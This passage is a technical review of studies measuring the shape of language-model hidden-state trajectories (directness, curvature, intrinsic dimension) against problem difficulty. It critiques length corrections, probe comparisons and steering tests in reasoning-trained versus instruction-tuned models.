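Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced this approach in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. They showed that if points are scattered evenly in d dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m is m^(−d). The average of log(r₂/r₁) is then 1/d, which is 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.05 in twenty. In twenty dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbors are therefore almost equally far away.

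Like other nearest-neighbor estimates, TwoNN allows for curvature. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. They fitted a line to the distribution of the ratios, whereas Gjølbye and colleagues used the average above.

### How length changes each statistic

Suppose a path consists of N steps of length 1, each in a random direction independent of the others. The squared distance from start to end is the sum of the squared steps, which is N, plus products of different steps, which average zero. The distance is therefore about √N. Since the path has length N, directness is about

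√N / N = N^(−1/2)

It is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.025 after 1,600, although the process that generates the steps never changes.

Directness can also fall faster than this. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes random walks in which each step also pulls the position back toward a center. In a high-dimensional space, such a walk at first moves away from the center like an ordinary random walk, until it reaches a distance where the pull balances the random drift. It then wanders over a sphere around the center. The distance from start to end stops growing while the path keeps getting longer, so directness falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. With the strongest pull, each state is independent of the one before, and directness is about equal to 1/N.

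| Steps | Straight line | Random walk | Independent states around a center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |

Hidden states may behave more like the last column than the random walk, because each contains its own token's vector, which can differ completely from the previous token's. Recording only every tenth token raises directness but doesn't change how fast it falls as the generation gets longer. A random walk of 1,600 tokens then has 160 steps and a directness of 0.079 instead of 0.025.

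The number of principal components also depends on length. A trajectory with T + 1 recorded states can vary in at most T directions, so PCA90 can't be large for a short one. How it grows depends on the type of walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that in a long random walk with many dimensions, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²)

The first component holds 61 percent of the variance and the first six hold just over 90 percent, so PCA90 stays at about 6 however long the walk is. A walk with a pull toward a center instead keeps spreading into new directions. If there are far fewer states than dimensions, their formulas imply that with a pull of 10 percent per step, PCA90 is about a fifth of the number of states, so doubling the length doubles PCA90.

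TwoNN's dimension estimate changes with length because a longer generation has more points, which brings neighbors closer together. Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on a plane with a little noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points, but it rose with more points because the distances between neighbors became small enough for the noise to matter.

Trajectories also violate the assumption that the points are scattered at random. On a straight path with even steps, every state except the two at the ends has its two nearest neighbors at the same distance, so log(r₂/r₁) is 0. The formula then gives a dimension of 2.9 for 4 states and 72 for 100, although a line has dimension 1.

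Length has no such mechanical effect on curvature variability, since the standard deviation of κ should approach a stable value as the trajectory gets longer. Curvature variability can still change with length if longer trajectories are more likely to include a few extreme bends, or if models write differently in long solutions.

### The correction and the sign reversal

For each model and layer, Gjølbye and colleagues averaged directness and the number of tokens over the attempts at each problem. They then fitted a line by least squares:

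Dᵢ = β₀ + β₁ log Nᵢ + residualᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the average directness on problem i and Nᵢ is the average number of tokens. The residual measures how much more direct the trajectories are than the line predicts for their length. The difficulty coupling is the Spearman correlation between these residuals and difficulty on the Rasch scale.

Removing length can reverse the sign of a correlation, as in this made-up example:

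| Difficulty | Tokens | Directness | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.11 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.12 | +0.005 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.07 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.08 | +0.005 |

The two hardest problems have the longest and least direct trajectories, so directness correlates with difficulty at −0.6. But at each length, the harder problem has the more direct trajectory, so the residuals after removing the effect of length correlate with difficulty at +0.45.

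On programming problems from Codeforces, the median correlation in the six reasoning-trained models went from −0.73 before the length correction to +0.41 after it. The change was similar in individual models such as QwQ-32B, where the correlation went from −0.70 to +0.41. In the matched baselines, the corrected median was close to zero.

The reversal is weak in mathematics, although Gjølbye and colleagues describe it as common to all three domains. The corrected median for reasoning-trained models was +0.05 in mathematics and +0.26 for satisfiability problems. In one mathematics result, for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, correcting for length changed the correlation from −0.54 to −0.03, removing nearly all of it without reversing its sign.

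Five attempts per problem were enough to measure the coupling on programming problems fairly well. Gjølbye and colleagues made 30 attempts per problem with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and got a coupling of +0.51. When they repeatedly drew five of the 30, the coupling averaged +0.44. Random variation between attempts therefore seems to make the coupling look slightly weaker than it is.

The correction removes the effect of length from directness but not from difficulty, whereas the probe analysis removed it from both the hidden states and the difficulty scores. Leaving it in difficulty limits how large the coupling can be. If log N accounts for 60 percent of the variance in difficulty, the Pearson correlation between difficulty and the residuals can't exceed √0.4, or about 0.63. The limit for a rank correlation should be similar. A model whose solution length closely follows difficulty may therefore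 have a low coupling even if directness depends strongly on the rest of the variation in difficulty.

### Do other corrections give the same result?

Besides fitting a straight line in log N, Gjølbye and colleagues tried removing the effect of length with a line in N^(−1/2), which would be exact for a random walk, and with a line relating log D to log N, which would be exact for any power of N. Their fourth method, length-binned matching, doesn't assume any formula because it compares problems with solutions of similar length.

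They ranked the models by difficulty coupling under each method and calculated how well the ranking agreed with the one under log N. The table gives these Spearman correlations, followed by the median curvature coupling of the reasoning-trained models on programming problems:

| Correction | Agreement with log N: directness | Agreement with log N: curvature variability | Median curvature coupling |
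|---|---|---|---|
| log N | – | – | −0.50 |
| N^(−1/2) | +0.96 | +0.96 | −0.46 |
| Log-log | −0.003 | +0.95 | −0.25 |
| Length-binned | −0.62 | +0.50 | −0.02 |

For directness, the log-log ranking bears no relation to the original, and the length-binned ranking is closer to the reverse of the original. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that directness is less stable under these two methods, but they say the gap in directness coupling between reasoning-trained models and baselines on programming problems remains under all four corrections, though its size varies.

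The two results are compatible only if the reasoning-trained models and the baselines overlap under at least one of the corrections, or if the rankings also include results from domains other than programming. If all six reasoning-trained models ranked above all five baselines on programming problems under both log N and length-binned matching, the two rankings of these eleven models would have a correlation of at least +0.5, even with the order within each group completely reversed. The reported correlation is −0.62. The difference between the group medians could still hold in either case, but it would be weaker evidence if the groups overlapped.

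One possible cause of the disagreement is that a straight line in log N has the wrong shape. The following example is hypothetical and does not come from Gjølbye and colleagues. Suppose directness is exactly 1/N, as for independent states around a center, so difficulty has no effect on it except through length:

| Steps (N) | Directness | Fitted by log N | Residual | Difficulty rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
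| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.04 | +0.09 | 4 |

Directness falls steeply at first and then levels off as trajectories get longer, but the fitted line keeps falling at the same rate. So the residuals form a U, and the longest trajectory looks too direct for its length.

Before the correction, directness correlates with difficulty at −0.8. Afterward, the correlation is +0.4, although the trajectories contain no information about difficulty beyond their length. A larger sample would not help, because replacing each problem with 125 identical ones leaves both correlations unchanged. The artifact depends on how difficulty relates to length. If the two shortest problems swapped difficulty ranks, the corrected correlation would be −0.2.

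Gjølbye and colleagues checked for leftover length effects by plotting the residuals against log N and calculating the Spearman correlation between the two. They found little remaining association for directness. But a Spearman correlation detects only a consistent rise or fall, and for the U-shaped residuals above it is just −0.2. Adding a squared term, (log N)², to the regression would test for a U more directly.

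The N^(−1/2) correction has the same fault in this example, leaving residuals of +0.04, −0.06, −0.03 and +0.05, which form a U about half as deep. Its close agreement with log N in the real data is therefore only weak evidence that either correction has removed the effect of length properly. The log-log correction fits the example exactly.

The coupling of +0.41 may not be an artifact. Real trajectories may not follow 1/N, and the log-log method gives extra weight to small differences among the least direct trajectories. Length-binned matching can also hide a real effect, because problems with solutions of similar length tend to vary less in difficulty. Still, the estimate depends on the formula for length, and the size of any misfit could differ between models that write solutions of different lengths.

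Gjølbye and colleagues present curvature variability as the more robust statistic, and its rankings agree better across methods. But its median coupling with difficulty shrinks from −0.50 to −0.02 under length-binned matching. Curvature variability also kept a moderate negative association with length after the log N correction. Since harder problems have longer solutions, this remaining association could account for some of the negative coupling with difficulty.

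The log N correction greatly weakened the correlations between difficulty and the two dimension statistics. In reasoning-trained models on programming problems, the median correlation went from +0.65 to +0.18 for PCA90 and from −0.41 to +0.03 for TwoNN. The negative TwoNN correlation before correction is surprising, because extra points should tend to raise the estimated dimension. Repetition may be the reason. If a long solution returns to the same phrases, some states will have one very close neighbor, which makes r₂/r₁ large and the estimated dimension small.

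### Predicting difficulty from dimension alone

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger relation between dimension and difficulty, but did not correct for length. The researchers selected 86 problems from the MATH benchmark, 43 from the easiest of its five levels and 43 from the hardest. They generated three solutions to each problem with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at every token, at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. Their statistic, effective dimension, is like PCA90 but uses thresholds of 90, 95 and 99 percent.

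A classifier using only these dimensions separated easy from hard problems well. The table shows its AUROC on problems left out of the fit, and the average effective dimension at the 95 percent threshold:

| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 133 | 186 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 127 | 206 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 155 | 285 | 0.96 |

A trajectory needs at least 286 states to have an effective dimension of 285, and models usually write more on hard problems. Length might therefore explain some of the high effective dimension that Masoomi and colleagues interpret as a sign of complex reasoning that explores many directions. A classifier that counted only tokens might predict difficulty nearly as well, but they report no such baseline.

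They did check whether their limit of 1,200 tokens caused the effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 16 percent of the solutions to hard problems reached the limit, compared with none for easy problems. Leaving out these solutions reduced the gap in effective dimension only slightly, from 129 to 119. This check rules out truncation as the cause, but the remaining solutions to hard problems can still be longer than those to easy ones.

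The classifier also reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 on the first 20 percent of each solution. This doesn't remove the effect of length either, because the classifier would still receive 60 states from a 300-token solution and 180 from a 900-token one.

Masoomi and colleagues used a fixed number of tokens only when predicting whether a solution would be correct. After 64 tokens, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.88. Most problems had either three correct solutions or three incorrect ones, so these scores, like those Bulut examined, mainly reflect differences between problems.

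The correctness classifier is also closer to a linear probe than the word "geometry" suggests. Masoomi and colleagues projected each hidden state onto 15 principal components and fitted a logistic regression to 77 features of the resulting path. Sixty are the coordinates of the average state, the first state, the last state and the average step, which are all weighted sums of hidden states. Only the other 17, which measure the spread of the states and the speed of movement between them, could add information that a linear probe on the same states would miss.

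Length appears to account for much of the relation between dimension and difficulty in the results of Gjølbye and colleagues. The fall from +0.65 to +0.18 was for reasoning-trained models on programming problems. The baselines, which include the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Masoomi and colleagues used, went from +0.24 to −0.03 on those problems. On mathematics problems, the results for PCA90 were mixed. The studies are hard to compare because Masoomi and colleagues used only the two extreme difficulty levels, which are easier to tell apart than levels along a continuous range. Reporting the AUROC of token count alone on the same 86 problems would show how much the effective dimension adds.

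## The comparison of reasoning models with their baselines

On programming problems, Gjølbye and colleagues found a higher difficulty coupling in every reasoning-trained model than in its baseline. Linear probes on the prompt showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of model, and probes on the generated text decoded difficulty better from the baselines. Better linear decodability therefore does not fully explain the difference in shape. The cause is unknown, but it may simply be that the two kinds of model write different text.

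### Six matched pairs

Each matched pair consists of a reasoning-trained model and an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. Four of the reasoning-trained models are R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on chains of thought from its larger model R1. The other two are the Qwen team's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, which had different reasoning training. The six pairs have only five baselines because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the baseline for two models.

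With three domains, this makes 18 comparisons. For each, Gjølbye and colleagues subtracted the baseline's result from the reasoning-trained model's on three measures: the difficulty coupling of directness, the best probe R² at the last prompt token, and the best probe R² during generation. They compared probe scores only within pairs, because model families differ in hidden-state size, tokenizer and prompt format.

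The table shows each pair's estimated abilities on the Rasch scale, with the reasoning-trained model first:

| Reasoning-trained model | Baseline | Programming | Mathematics | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.99 / −3.28 | 1.57 / 1.59 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.34 / −2.84 | 1.75 / 1.88 | 0.74 / 0.25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.64 / −1.89 | 1.66 / 2.04 | 1.16 / 0.31 |
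| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.82 / −1.89 | 1.87 / 2.04 | 1.21 / 0.31 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.71 / −4.61 | 1.22 / 0.27 | 0.53 / −0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Phi-4 | 0.34 / −2.06 | 2.99 / 2.05 | 1.38 / 0.33 |

The reasoning-trained models' odds of solving a given programming problem are about 10 to 50 times those of their baselines. But in mathematics, four of the six models score slightly below their baselines.

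The models in a pair also differ in how much of their output is measured. On programming problems, the measured segment typically makes up 97 percent of QwQ-32B's output but only 38 percent of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's. QwQ-32B can draft code inside its reasoning, whereas the baseline's measured segment ends as soon as it starts a code block.

Gjølbye and colleagues list this asymmetry as a limitation. When they used the full output instead, the coupling changed by at most 0.03 in the reasoning-trained models and 0.22 in the baselines. The largest change is about half the gap they found on programming problems, so the choice of segment probably doesn't explain that gap by itself.

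### Difficulty coupling in three domains

The table gives the median coupling between directness and difficulty, with the reasoning-trained models first. A positive value means trajectories on harder problems are more direct than their length predicts.

| Domain | All attempts | Successful attempts only | Failed attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 / −0.04 | +0.40 / −0.11 | +0.10 / 0.00 |
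| Mathematics | +0.05 / −0.11 | +0.03 / +0.05 | −0.02 / −0.03 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 / +0.24 | +0.51 / +0.23 | +0.31 / +0.16 |

The gap on programming problems is too large to be sampling noise. With 500 problems, a coupling near zero has a standard error of about 0.045, and the gap between the medians is 0.45. The gap also doesn't depend on one layer. In a typical reasoning-trained model, the coupling was +0.26 at the weakest of the five recorded layers, while in a typical baseline it was +0.08 at the strongest. However, the size of the gap depends on the formula used to remove the effect of length.

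R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B provide the closest comparison because they share a baseline. They had different reasoning training but almost the same coupling (+0.40 and +0.41), while their baseline had a coupling of −0.14. Still, the six pairs are not six independent confirmations, since they all used the same problems and four of the reasoning-trained models learned from R1.

The two groups also differed in how curvature variability changed with difficulty on programming problems. The median coupling was −0.52 in the reasoning-trained models and −0.02 in the baselines. On harder problems, the reasoning-trained models' trajectories therefore bent more evenly than their length predicted.

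The gap in mathematics is small and less certain. Summarizing the same data by each model's median over layers puts the baselines at −0.05 instead of −0.11. For Phi-4-Reasoning, some alternative cutoffs for the measured text gave a coupling of about −0.6. On satisfiability problems, the reasoning models and the baselines had positive couplings of about the same size, so Gjølbye and colleagues say the reasoning-specific effect depends on the domain.

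### Successful and failed attempts

Harder problems have more failures, so the coupling could come from a difference between successful and failed attempts. To check, Gjølbye and colleagues recalculated it separately for each. On programming problems, the gap was 0.51 among successful attempts but only 0.10 among failed ones. They conclude that the main pattern holds in both, but it is much weaker when the models fail.

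The comparison among successful attempts also has a weakness, because the baselines each solved only 52 to 183 of the 500 programming problems at least once, while the reasoning-trained models each solved 257 to 362. The problems a baseline can solve are mostly easy, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken any correlation. With only 52 problems, the standard error of the correlation is also about 0.14.

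On satisfiability problems, the gap was 0.02 over all attempts, but 0.28 among successful attempts and 0.15 among failed ones. The close match over all attempts may therefore partly reflect how each model's mix of successes and failures changes with difficulty. Success is also less informative in this domain because the answer is either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" and about half the problems are of each kind, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time.

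### The first tenth of the solution

Gjølbye and colleagues also measured how early the coupling appears. They calculated directness for the first 10 percent of each solution, then the first 20 percent, and so on. On programming problems, the coupling in all six reasoning-trained models was within 0.05 of its final value after the first 10 percent. On math problems, it grew gradually in three of the six. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it started negative and became positive only after about two thirds of the solution.

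This early onset seems to suggest that a model starts hard programming problems differently. But a tenth of a long solution contains more tokens than a tenth of a short one, so the comparison still depends on the length correction. Suppose directness depends only on length and falls as some power of it:

D = cN^(−a)

Taking the first tenth of every solution multiplies every value of D by the same number, 10^a. The residuals after the log N correction keep their order, and the coupling stays the same. A coupling caused entirely by a badly fitting length correction would therefore also appear from the first 10 percent onward. Comparing the first 500 tokens of every solution would avoid the problem, because all the trajectories would have the same length.

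The average directness is also puzzling. In a random walk, directness falls by a factor of about three between the first tenth of the path and the whole path. Gjølbye and colleagues describe average directness on programming problems as approximately flat over the same range, at every level of difficulty. Longer solutions are less direct than shorter ones, but a single solution apparently doesn't become much less direct as it continues. If so, longer solutions are not less direct merely because they are longer, and the length correction may remove some real differences between problems.

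A model's hidden states may reveal whether a solution will succeed later than they reveal how hard the question is. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, recorded the final-layer hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct just before each numbered step of its solutions to grade-school mathematics questions. Between the first two steps, the state moved about as far in correct solutions as in incorrect ones (170.1 versus 169.8). Between the last step and the final answer, it moved 115.0 in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones. Classifiers predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.63 from the first two steps and 0.83 from the end of the solution. Each question had only one solution, so the classifiers may have been detecting hard questions rather than failing attempts.

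### Where linear probes differ

On programming problems, the probe gaps at the last prompt token were near zero, and their sign varied between pairs. During generation, the gaps were negative, meaning probes decoded difficulty better from the baselines. Even so, the best probes on the reasoning-trained models did far better than simple features of the prompt.

The satisfiability problems show almost the opposite pattern. The two groups had nearly the same median coupling, but the best R² during generation was 0.16 to 0.33 in the reasoning-trained models and 0.36 to 0.50 in the baselines. Models can therefore differ in linear decodability even when their coupling is similar.

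Sun and colleagues also found that reasoning training left much of a model's linear structure in place. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained only to predict text, with the instruction-tuned and R1-Distill versions. Linear probes trained on one version to identify the step number usually reached an accuracy above 0.90 on the others. The clearest change after reasoning training was that a probe could detect from the earliest layer that the final answer was near, with an accuracy above 0.99, compared with 0.80 in the instruction-tuned model. For steps 3 to 5, the probes were less accurate on the R1-Distill model than on the other two. These results concern progress through a solution rather than difficulty, but they make it less surprising that reasoning training did not improve difficulty probes.

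### Changes of strategy and expressions of doubt

The generated text offers some clues to what the coupling reflects. Gjølbye and colleagues had three small language models label every sentence of the programming solutions, without access to the problem's difficulty or the trajectory measurements. The labels included changing strategy, expressing uncertainty, correcting an error and verifying a result. The researchers used the majority label for each sentence, and agreement between the three models was substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

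They then estimated what share of the relation between difficulty and directness each behavior could statistically account for. For example, suppose one more unit of difficulty goes with 0.5 more units of strategy changes, and at a fixed difficulty, one more unit of strategy changes goes with 0.6 more units of directness. The indirect path through strategy changes is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the total relation between difficulty and directness is 0.4, the share is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75 percent. The share can exceed 100 percent if the rest of the relation has the opposite sign.

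In the four R1-Distill models, changes of strategy accounted for 71 to 145 percent and expressions of uncertainty for 91 to 141 percent. These behaviors overlap, so their shares can sum to more than 100 percent. In QwQ-32B, the shares were only 28 and 12 percent. In Phi-4-Reasoning, verification accounted for 85 percent and uncertainty for −6 percent. Since the coupling is similar in all these models even though the shares differ so much, no single behavior is likely to explain it.

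Changing strategy goes with more direct trajectories, possibly because a new approach moves the model to a different region of hidden-state space. A model that keeps working on one approach may instead return to similar hidden states, which makes the path longer without taking it far from its start.

If strategy changes make trajectories more direct, directness should be higher around the changes themselves. Gjølbye and colleagues divided the solutions into windows of 100 tokens and compared windows with many and few strategy changes. They found significant but small differences in five of seven models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had the highest share for strategy changes (145 percent), showed no significant difference. In that model at least, strategy changes may be common on problems with direct trajectories without making those trajectories more direct.

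### What follows from the two results

The argument from the programming results has three premises:

1. The difficulty coupling is higher in the reasoning-trained models than in their baselines.
2. Linear probes do not decode difficulty better from the reasoning-trained models.
3. If the higher coupling were only a by-product of better linear decodability, linear probes would decode difficulty better from those models.

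Better linear decodability therefore does not fully explain the higher coupling. Gjølbye and colleagues also conclude this, and add that the models may still differ in how they use information about difficulty.

How well the data support the second premise depends on the precision of the probe scores. For an R² near 0.3 and 500 problems, the standard error is approximately

2 × √0.3 × (1 − 0.3) / √500 ≈ 0.03

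The difference between two models then has a standard error of up to about 0.05, so a true difference of 0.05 in a single pair could easily go unnoticed. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variance it accounts for, so couplings of 0.41 and −0.04 correspond to R² values of about 0.17 and almost zero. A gap that large would be more than three standard errors and hard to miss.

The probes also predict only the part of difficulty that length does not. Length probably follows difficulty more closely in the reasoning-trained models, because before the length correction, directness had a correlation with difficulty of −0.70 in QwQ-32B and −0.25 in its baseline. Suppose length accounts for 50 percent of the variation in difficulty in a reasoning-trained model and 10 percent in its baseline, and probes explain 30 and 40 percent of the rest. If the hidden states also encode length linearly,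 the totals are

reasoning-trained: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

baseline: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

The reasoning-trained model would then have the higher total, despite its lower probe score. The second premise is therefore well supported only for the part of difficulty that length does not predict.

After the correction, directness has no linear relation to log N, so it can correlate only with the part of difficulty that log N does not predict. The coupling and the probe score therefore both depend on roughly the same part of difficulty, and better decoding of length could not produce the coupling gap.

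### What the comparison leaves open

The results do not show that the models encode difficulty nonlinearly. In the earlier four-state example, directness varied with difficulty in the reasoning-trained model, even though a linear probe on the last state could separate the easy problem from the hard one.

The results also do not show that shape contains more information about difficulty than linear probes can decode. The coupling of 0.41 squares to about 0.17, which is not directly comparable to the probes' R² of 0.22 to 0.37 because the first is a share of all the variation in difficulty and the second is a share of what remains after removing length. If length accounts for half of the variation, directness explains 0.17/0.5 = 0.34 of the remainder, which is within the probes' range. Directness, a single number computed from the trajectory, may therefore predict difficulty about as well as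 a probe with thousands of weights.

A correlation between shape and difficulty does not show that the models use this relation when they solve problems, since it could be a side effect of how they write. Gjølbye and colleagues tried to erase or steer the probe's direction, but the results did not identify that direction as a cause of the coupling.

The study also doesn't establish that reasoning training caused the gap, because the two models in a pair differ in other ways, most obviously in ability. The coupling gap is largest in programming, where the ability gap is also largest, and small in mathematics, where most pairs have similar abilities. Perhaps a model's trajectory depends on difficulty only if the model has some chance of solving the problem.

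Some of the data suggest that ability isn't the whole explanation. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has a programming ability of −0.99 and a coupling of about +0.48, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is only somewhat weaker, at −1.89, and has a coupling of −0.14. QwQ-32B is much stronger than both but has a coupling of +0.41, so coupling doesn't rise steadily with ability. The baselines' hidden states also distinguish harder problems from easier ones, since linear probes can decode difficulty from them.

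Instruction tuning could also have caused the gap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so neither is an earlier version of the other. If the base model already had a high coupling and instruction tuning removed it, the pair would show the same gap as if reasoning training had created the coupling. Adding the base model to the comparison, as Sun and colleagues did, would help distinguish these possibilities.

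"Reasoning training" also covers different methods, which may have different effects. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares nine base models with reasoning-trained counterparts. Hybrid models recovered about 76 percent of the performance gap when the counterparts were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, but only 11 percent when they were trained by distillation, the method used for the R1-Distill models. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. A similar coupling in two models could therefore have different origins.

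### Could the text alone explain the gap?

Hidden states depend on the text the model has generated, and reasoning-trained models write different text from their baselines. For example, if reasoning-trained models' solutions to hard problems contain more changes of strategy, that difference in the text alone may change the trajectory's shape. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that the content of a solution can affect its trajectory.

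In ordinary text, the words that look like turning points to a reader are not always the ones that change the hidden state's trajectory most. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) measured how far each word moved the hidden state from the path set by the preceding words. Common connectives such as "and" and "that" often caused a large deviation, even where they were easy to predict. Words such as "however" and "then" were harder to predict but often caused only a small one.

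In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers inserted the word "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in a base model's response, without training the model further. At every position they tested, the hidden states that followed at first became more similar to those for reasoning texts in the training data. Such similarity doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Starting the response with "Problem" moved the states toward texts about reasoning, but the model solved only 6.3 percent of the problems.

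The words in a passage also reveal much about its kind of reasoning. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, labeled passages by what the model was doing, such as recalling a formula or making a deduction. Classifiers that used only the words identified these operations with an average AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and 0.80 for Gemma4-31B. Linear readouts of the hidden states reached 0.94 and 0.90, so the hidden states contained information that the passage's word counts did not. Blocking the model's attention to the preceding reasoning changed the states at the start of a passage, which shows that some of this information came from earlier text.

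A similar baseline for the programming study would predict length-corrected directness from the words of each solution. A more direct test would feed the reasoning-trained model's solutions to its baseline model and record the baseline model's hidden states. If the coupling appeared there too, the text would be enough to produce it; otherwise, the difference would have to lie in how the models process the text. Gjølbye and colleagues have published the generated solutions, so other researchers could run this test.

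It would also help to explain why instruction-tuned models sometimes show a strong relation between shape and difficulty. Masoomi and colleagues found a strong relation in three such models on mathematics problems, although they did not correct for length. The largest model succeeded in 48 percent of its attempts at the hard problems, so the relation did not depend on the problems being completely beyond it.

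### A variable that became more readable but less parallel

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, June 2026) found a different mismatch between geometry and linear decoding. Zeng and Wang gave 11 open-weight language models a game with four made-up words. The model chose "left" or "right" for each word and received a reward for each correct choice. From time to time, the game switched between two hidden contexts without warning, which reversed the correct choice for every word. A model that had learned the rule could make one mistake after a switch and then choose correctly for the other three words.

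Zeng and Wang separated the games in which a model made this inference from those in which it did not. They measured how well a linear classifier could decode the context, the correct response and the size of the reward from the hidden states. They also calculated a parallelism score, which measures whether a variable shifts the hidden state in the same direction whatever the values of the other variables. The score is an average cosine similarity, so it is 1 for parallel shifts and 0 for shifts at right angles.

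The context was easier to decode in games with inference than in games without it (86 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent), and its parallelism score was higher (0.55, compared with 0.47). The response and the reward were also easier to decode in games with inference, but their parallelism scores were lower.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. In context A, "left" is at (0, 0) and "right" is at (1, 0). In context B, they are at (0, 10) and (1, 10). The shift from left to right is (1, 0) in both contexts, so the parallelism score is 1. If the two "right" states move to (3, 3) and (3, 7), left and right differ by 3 instead of 1 in the first coordinate, which makes the response easier to decode from noisy states. But the shifts are now (3, 3) and (3, −3), which are at right angles, so the parallelism score is 0.

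Parallelism matters when a readout has to work in a new context. In the second arrangement, a classifier trained only on context A would place the boundary halfway between that context's two states, at x + y = 3, and would label both states in context B as "right". Zeng and Wang measured this kind of transfer separately by testing classifiers on combinations of variables absent from their training data. Accuracy on these tests for the context variable was 67 percent in games with inference and 58 percent in the others. Accuracy for the reward was lower in games with inference, even though ordinary decoding had improved.

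The mismatch in this study is between two properties of a cloud of points, whereas directness depends on the order of states along a path. Both studies may also be confounded. Larger models made the inference more often, and the response in those models was also easier to decode and less parallel. Model size could therefore explain part of the difference between the two groups of games, just as ability could explain part of the gap on programming problems.

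Zeng and Wang also changed the geometry directly. They trained the models to make the shifts for each variable more parallel, without training them to predict the correct responses. The share of games with inference rose from 16 to 43 percent. Applying the training only to the lower layers had little effect, while applying it to the higher layers raised accuracy on the first test of inference by 21 percentage points. The training used the true context of each trial, so the models may have learned something about the rule from those labels as well as from the change in geometry. Gjølbye and colleagues did not run the closest equivalent, which would be to train models to produce more direct trajectories on hard problems.

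## Erasing and steering the difficulty direction

A probe's score is a correlation, so it can't show whether a model's trajectories depend on the direction the probe measures. Gjølbye and colleagues tested this by removing the direction from hidden states and adding more of it. Neither change had a clear effect on the coupling between difficulty and directness. They concluded that the direction does not produce the coupling, but their tests would have missed most of the ways it could.

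The tests used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One test also used the matched baseline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a negative control on programming problems, because it already has almost no coupling.

### Which direction to test

The researchers refitted the difficulty probe at the layer and position where it had scored best. Because the probe used standardized hidden states, they divided each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding hidden-state entry to return to the original units. They then scaled the result to length 1, giving the difficulty direction d̂.

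The direction that best predicts difficulty may differ from the direction in which hidden states change with difficulty. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is difficulty plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But on average, hard problems differ from easy ones only in the first number, so the hidden state changes with difficulty along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to a hidden state would also lower the second number, which doesn't depend on difficulty.

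*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. Steering along the best probe's direction worked less well than steering along directions closer to the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

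### Removing the direction from saved trajectories

The first test, nullspace projection, removes whatever part of a hidden state lies along d̂:

h′ = h − (d̂ · h) d̂

Gjølbye and colleagues applied this formula to saved trajectories at five layers and recalculated the coupling. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random directions. On programming problems, the reasoning-trained model's coupling stayed the same to four decimal places at every layer. On mathematics problems, it changed by at most 0.02 percent.

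The paper reports that the change was below 0.03 percent in every model, but in the baseline it reached 1.45 percent at one layer. This was a tiny change in a value already close to zero, from −0.0113 to −0.0111. At another layer, the baseline's p-value was 0.01. A p-value that low would occur by chance in at least one of the 15 comparisons about one time in seven.

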